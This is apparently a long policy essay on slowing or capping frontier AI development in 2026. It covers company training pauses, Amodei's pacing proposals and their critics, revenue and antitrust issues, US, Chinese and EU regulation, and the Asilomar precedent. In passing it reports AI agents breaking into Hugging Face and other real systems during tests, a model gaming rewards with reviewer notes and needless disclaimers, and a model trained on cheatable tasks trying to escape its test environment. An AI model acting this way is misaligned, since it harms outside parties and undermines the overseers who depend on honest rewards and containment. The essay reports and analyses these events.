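OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let each kind of work resume once staff decided it was safe. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, as was much of the work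 on Astra.

Holding back that run came closer to a capability cap than anything else in these cases, because models acquire much of their skill at long tasks through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI planned to go ahead with the run once smaller runs had produced enough evidence of good behaviour, and some training of Astra continued under stricter security. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was evaluating a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

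During the pause, OpenAI's staff isolated programs from each other and from the internet, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and extended their monitoring. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures for them. It did estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Unlike a pause, which is temporary, monitoring uses this computing power for as long as the company continues it, and a rival that doesn't monitor can use the same amount for training.

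Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than waiting for a fixed period. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) argues that nothing guarantees companies will do so, partly because of market pressure.

### Anthropic's less visible pauses

Anthropic had slowed parts of its own training several times by then. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. The model had begun leaving notes in its code for an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

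By spring, Anthropic was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic reported this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after its models, too, had broken into real systems during tests.

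After those incidents, Anthropic paused reinforcement learning on its higher-risk practice tasks for several weeks and had resumed most of them by the end of August. The company suspects that its work in the spring prevented worse behaviour, which is plausible but hard to check. It also admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the incidents happened. The extra time led to better safeguards, but Anthropic couldn't predict where the next failure would occur.

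Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both companies paused while reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar share sales. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Predictability matters because rivals can't plan around a pause they hear about only afterwards.

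### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

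*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Customers keep all the models they already have.

Amodei's second commitment concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research on making future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

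People disagree about how much time these measures gain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. (Lifland works at the AI Futures Project.)

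The estimates differ so much partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, whereas Lifland's figure implies more than 90%. They may also be measuring different things. Amodei is probably estimating when the next model will be ready, and Lifland is estimating when AI in general will become dangerous, which depends on much more than one training run.

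Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it for every new model. In his projections, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Each of these estimated delays is the middle of a wide range.

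A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees could check, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

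Of these measures, only the interruptions to training limited capability, and only while they lasted. The 14-day wait restricts one use of a finished model. No company in these cases removed an ability from a model or permanently gave up a planned model.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI was essentially impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*. By September he was calling for a slowdown, although he still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have been a mistake.

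Amodei asks what anyone would have done with the extra time in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 can do all these things, so researchers can learn from what goes wrong.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August supports this. Researchers trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less, which suggests that cleaner practice tasks help. A model from 2023 would have been too weak for the experiment to reveal much.

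The argument is weaker for other uses of a pause. Those who signed the 2023 letter wanted to write shared safety rules, which doesn't require a model that can hack. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic did during their pauses was fairly ordinary computer security that they could have started earlier. An earlier pause might have given them better isolation and monitoring before the break-ins of 2026. It might also have achieved nothing, because companies had little reason to spend money on containing agents that barely worked.

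If, as Amodei argues, researchers can learn about alignment only from models capable of harm, the best time to slow down is also when the race is most intense and a delay would set a developer back the most.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and he fears this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which he thinks the agents did little damage only because they weren't more capable. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urges every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, since other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

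His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators continuous access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he thinks the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

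That amounts to a promise to cap capability if no safeguard is possible. But the essay's opening argument includes no test for when Anthropic should lose its confidence. Lacking a proven safeguard evidently isn't enough, because the company still can't confirm that a model is aligned and plans to train the next one anyway. A developer could always believe that a solution was a year or two away.

Amodei also argues that a leading company can improve the others by example. When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

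### Critics who want a longer slowdown

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to build the missing safeguards. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI doing some of the safety research, and that the American lead over China is much too short for that.

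They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. If Lifland is right, a slowdown that ends when the American lead runs out will end too early. Neither he nor Amodei can prove his estimate of how hard the problem is, because nobody has solved it yet.

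In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei's idea of leading by example. He argues that Anthropic is in two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. That is a bad trade-off if, as he believes, even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place. But Amodei thinks the example is weaker from there, and it is unclear how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind.

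In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85, and responds, "You need to stop the car!" Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a far more powerful system. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, but the actual delay would probably be shorter because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

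### Critics who oppose a coordinated delay

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects an industry-wide slowdown because he thinks developers already have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". People won't want AI agents that don't do what they ask, he wrote in September. His example was Meta's own agent, Muse, whose release Meta delayed over safety concerns without first asking other companies to do the same, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

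ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta delayed Muse for several months, longer than the six weeks Anthropic has announced so far. Meta held back without waiting for its rivals, but it was delaying a product release and presumably knew what it had to fix.

Zuckerberg is right that customers punish an agent that ignores their instructions, but they have less reason to punish one that harms somebody else while following them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had set, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. Zuckerberg also points out that companies face "significant liability" for harm, which gives them a reason to protect outsiders. Liability works for harm a company can afford to pay for, but no court can make a company compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. Amodei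 and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it is not enough by itself.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies train on, said that companies should pause if they notice that their product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He therefore accepts that a company should sometimes stop on its own, but he disagrees with Amodei about whether companies should slow down before they notice a problem, and whether they need laws or an industry-wide slowdown. His rule depends on companies noticing problems in time, but OpenAI and Anthropic found gaps in their safeguards only after their models had broken into other people's systems.

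Zuckerberg shares one of Amodei's worries, the race towards recursive self-improvement. He wants companies to commit most of their computing power to serving customers instead, and says Meta is doing this. The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring a similar division by law. A company that adopts one voluntarily can reverse it as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast that even a short delay could cost it a lot. In August, Kahn (2026) reported that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Its securities filing of 2 November showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth was about 47%, down from about 144% in the second quarter.

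Suppose revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, all of the growth depends on new models, and a six-week delay pushes everything back by six weeks. Revenue at any later date would then be about 16% lower than without the delay. In a quarter when Anthropic would otherwise have made $25 billion in revenue, it would make about $4 billion less. The real loss should be smaller, because existing models can attract new customers and some research continues during a delay.

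The same filing shows that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would average nearly $90 billion a year, more than the company's annual revenue at that rate. Anthropic already made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

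Such commitments make an open-ended cap much harder to accept than a six-week delay. During a short delay, Anthropic can use its computing power to serve customers or study safety. If a cap lasted several years, the company would have to pay for that capacity by finding enough new customers for its existing models. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates how much a long cap would cost a company like Anthropic, because companies that pace in the model keep earning money and have no fixed costs.

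At a conference in September, Amodei suggested that there was a lot of room for growth even if AI progress froze, saying that companies were using only about 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. If that is right, sales of existing models could grow many times over, and a cap that applied to everyone might not ruin the industry. A company that stopped improving its models while its rivals continued would be worse off, because its customers could switch to a better model. Rojas notes that many of Anthropic's business customers plan around its release schedule.

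The November delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares had recently begun trading and had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before Amodei's announcement. On the morning of the announcement they rose about 8% to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026), citing Reuters. Investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or liked Amodei's proposal to make rivals slow down too. One morning's trading can't show how they would react to a year-long delay.

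### Whether companies may slow down together

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Altman and Musk had both backed Amodei's proposal within days.

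US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of rivals who agree to limit what they produce. A company that slows down on its own doesn't break this rule, so the subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. It isn't clear that executives publicly praising each other's essays counts as one. Companies also have broad legal protection when they ask the government to regulate their industry, even if the regulation would reduce competition.

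If the companies did agree to slow down, they might violate antitrust law even if their intentions were good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and only Congress can make exceptions.

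Companies are therefore free to slow down alone, but doing so hurts them the most. Slowing down together would hurt each of them less but could expose them to legal action. In his first essay, Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. In its August statement, Anthropic likewise asks for a "lawful" way to coordinate.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because they may have different activities in mind. OpenAI can publish its monitoring methods, and Anthropic can adopt them, without either company promising to build less. A joint capability cap would require companies to promise not to train models above a certain level, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

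For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the dispute. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which kinds of cooperation the government does not intend to challenge, but customers could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did. An exemption passed by Congress could block such lawsuits, though it might also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to compete less.

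## Why governments have not set capability limits

No major government has passed a law that slows every AI developer at once. Such a law would spare each developer the disadvantage of slowing down alone and the legal risk of agreeing with others to slow down. Several governments require companies to publish safety plans or test models before release, but a developer can generally still train the most capable model it can afford.

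### California's SB 1047

California came close to a stricter rule in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. If the finished model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything beyond training and testing.

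Under SB 1047, the developer of our pathogen model could therefore have finished training it, but could not have sold it without a working filter. The bill would have removed much of the reward for training a model that nobody could make safe, though it did not cap capability.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He warned against curtailing innovation in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

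Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, as the toxin program that ran on a laptop shows, but that is a reason to regulate small models as well as large ones. His argument that rules should depend on where a model is used makes sense for software that screens job applicants. It makes less sense for a model that a thief could copy or that might escape human control, because the danger then doesn't depend on where the developer meant to use it.

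OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A company can weaken its policy and still comply with SB 53 by publishing the new version and its reasons. Such a law makes public a change like Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but doesn't prevent it.

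### President Trump's response to the slowdown call

The Trump administration had opposed slowing AI long before Amodei called for it. In January 2025, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. A month later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That summer the administration published its AI Action Plan, which treats winning the AI race as essential to national security and the economy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

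In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. Even 90 days would only have delayed release, without limiting what the models could do.

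Amodei's call in September gave Trump an unusual opportunity, because the heads of several companies that would have to slow down had backed it, but Trump didn't take it. On 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The reasons on record are American dominance, economic growth and China. These would count against a six-month cap as well as an indefinite one, so a better plan for ending a cap probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

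### The White House Accord

On the same day, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, not just systems that outperform humans. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

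The text fills one page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
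3. An independent outside auditor who checks the same controls.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes a statement that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements, so a company that ignores it faces only embarrassment. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

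All four layers of the accord depend on problems being fixable. If an auditor reported that a company had no reliable way to detect a misaligned model, the board committee would have to make sure the company solved the problem. If nobody knows how to solve it, the accord provides no further step, such as halting training until someone does. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included that step on paper, and five of the six companies, all but Nvidia, had signed them. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility".

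According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House task force has since set a deadline for one of the layers, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Restrictions that the government does not publicise

Officials seem to be more cautious in private than in public. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it isn't clear why officials keep it quiet.

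That report is some evidence that the government doesn't leave everything to the companies, but it doesn't show that the government has capped capability. A company could respond to a rejection by adding a filter, restricting access or retraining the model, and only retraining would be likely to reduce the model's abilities. Nobody outside the process can tell which of these happened.

A coalition of advocacy groups has asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy also weakens whatever restraint the reviews produce, because rival companies and foreign governments can't ease off in response if they don't know whether officials held back a model.

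### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks described the legislation that Amodei proposed in November as regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulations to serve itself, for example by supporting requirements that only established companies can afford. If Sacks is right, a cap would protect Anthropic from new competitors more than it would protect the public from AI.

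In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A company trying to burden its competitors with heavy rules would probably not draft light ones, so Hashim's evidence suggests that Anthropic was instead protecting its interests by avoiding strict rules for itself.

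Whether a limit favours established companies also depends on its design. A flat licence fee is hardest on start-ups, while a ceiling on capability restricts the leader first and lets others catch up. The version of the FRONTIER Act that reached Congress in July was designed to spare small firms. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

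The charge that a bill's rules would benefit Anthropic is a good reason to read the bill closely, but it doesn't settle whether a cap is a good idea, because the same rules might still prevent a disaster.

### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

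| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limit on release | Government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
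| Limit on training | Not directly | Not directly | Possible, through limits on what goes into development |
| Limit on the rate of capability growth | No | No | Possible |

The MONITOR Act is in one sense the strictest about release, because a company would need permission for each one. But companies use new models internally first, and AI research is one of the main uses. A company could leave a dangerous model unreleased and still use it to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well.

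It is also the only one of the three that could directly limit how fast capabilities grow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, could make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, which would presumably include computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

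This is pacing written into law, and it could become a cap if CAISI set the permitted growth at or near zero. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, however, companies specify the bounds, so CAISI would need the power to reject bounds that were too high. It would also need a way to measure growth. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup varied widely with the method of analysis, and a company near its legal limit could choose the method that showed the least growth.

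Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. By the estimate Carlsmith cites, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall to about a fifth in that time. A compute limit that seemed strict when Congress wrote it could therefore be loose by the time it took effect.

One power that would apply almost at once would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes this as a targeted authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That fits a model caught attacking hospitals better than one that nobody can tell is misaligned or not, because there may be no immediate danger to point to until it is too late. Jacobs also rejects the premise of the White House Accord: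 "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception."

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Its sponsors present it as a response to the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill sets no limit, but a regulator would struggle to restrict capability growth it had never measured.

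None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. In September, however, Senate negotiators had wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with a ban on state AI rules, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). States are still proposing AI rules. California legislators introduced bills targeting recursive self-improvement when their new session opened in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

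Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances. The bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and so far one Republican has publicly backed a limit on growth.

### China

Chinese leaders describe AI as dangerous and as a field in which China must catch up. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of early warning and emergency response. He also told officials to face up to China's gaps in basic theory and key technologies and to close them through self-reliance. The 2024 safety framework from China's national cybersecurity standards committee mentions the risk that AI might one day try to seize control from humans.

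China already controls the release of AI models more tightly than the United States openly does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most chatbots to the public. But the official standard for those assessments begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The rules also exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public, so a Chinese company can train a model of any capability without breaking them.

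A broad cap would also conflict with China's economic policy. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could in principle meet those targets with today's models, but they are unlikely to welcome a limit on a technology they have told every industry to adopt.

Beijing has concrete reason to be suspicious of American proposals, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to create barriers. In his September essay, Amodei asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, which a Chinese official could reasonably read as a request for China to stay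 behind.

Chinese scholars have been more open to limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both prominent computer scientists at Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers in Beijing in calling for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. This ban is close to what the SAFE AI Act would allow. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister also at Tsinghua, said in Paris in 2025 that worsening relations with the United States were harming efforts to manage AI's risks. These scholars have some access to policymakers but don't decide policy.

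The form of a limit matters a great deal to the country that is behind. A limit on how much both countries could raise capability each year would preserve the American lead for as long as the agreement lasted, while a fixed ceiling would let China catch up. American officials would presumably prefer the first and Chinese officials the second, even if both were equally afraid of losing control of AI.

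### The European Union

The EU's AI Act can stop a company from selling a model that lacks adequate safeguards, but it can't stop the company from training one. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. If these measures aren't enough, the European Commission can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

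The EU AI Act regulates products sold in the EU, so it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption also reflects what the EU can enforce. Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, and the Commission can keep those models out of Europe but can't inspect training runs outside the EU. A developer that loses European sales may still think the next model is worth building.

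A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further than the Act. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is nominally another conditional cap, but each company writes its own definition of acceptable risk, which gives it considerable discretion. Seven months after signing, Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its own policy.

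The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026, so applying the law in the first year meant paperwork and conversations with companies. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has also been under pressure to loosen its AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Those rules are separate from the ones for frontier models, but they had a similar problem, since the law required safeguards that nobody had yet specified. The Commission's proposal was to delay the safeguard requirements rather than hold back the technology until the standards were ready.

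### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, news organisations reported that the US government had asked for a limit on AI capability in one narrow area, the mathematics behind encryption. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems too hard for anyone to solve in a useful time. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

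VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since challenged those reports, so the exact request remains in dispute.

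Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded on 5 December with a joint statement confirming that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

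The reported request concerned what researchers did with the models, so even that was not quite a capability cap. The models would have kept their mathematical ability, which would be hard to remove without making them worse at mathematics in general. The request was still striking because the administration had promised not to stifle AI.

This limit was easier to ask for than a general one for several reasons. The government's own secrets were at stake, along with everyone else's. The work had little commercial value, so a pause would have cost the companies little. The safeguard also already exists, in new "post-quantum" encryption standards that use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Officials could say that a pause would end once enough of the internet had switched, though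 that might take years.

Being ahead of China became a reason to stop the research, although competition with China is usually an argument for continuing. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. The same reasoning could apply to any dangerous capability that a thief can copy, including the virology in our pathogen model.

Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to rivals, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument in cryptography, where finding a weakness early gives people time to replace the flawed system. It would be weaker for a capability that has no replacement or defence ready, because an early discovery would warn defenders but give them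 nothing to switch to.

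## Earlier technologies, international agreements and checking compliance

Scientists and governments have limited dangerous technologies before, both when a safeguard was nearly ready and when none was expected soon. Biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped funding certain virus research in 2014. States have also restricted nuclear tests and banned biological weapons, with mixed results.

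### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University joined the DNA of a monkey virus that can cause tumours to DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such molecules could get into living *E. coli*, which is common in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule out the danger and put off further experiments.

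In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria a type of resistance they did not already have, and the other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that many scientists objected but everyone complied.

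Seven months later about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work. By then they expected to have a safeguard. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that researchers could build bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". American guidelines issued in 1976 required such strains for riskier work. On average, only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside.

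The participants kept a few experiments on hold because no containment was good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and working with toxin genes. This approach resembled the if-then commitments that AI companies adopted half a century later, because it allowed research to proceed only where safeguards were adequate.

Nobody inspected laboratories to enforce the halt, but the field was small, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most American work and could have withheld its money. Scientists gave up some months of research that had no practical application yet. Berg doubts that the same approach would work where people have strong economic interests, as they do in most of the AI industry.

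The feared dangers also never appeared. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, until most such experiments needed no regulation. We therefore can't tell from this case how long scientists would have held back if the danger had been real and the weakened bacteria had not worked.

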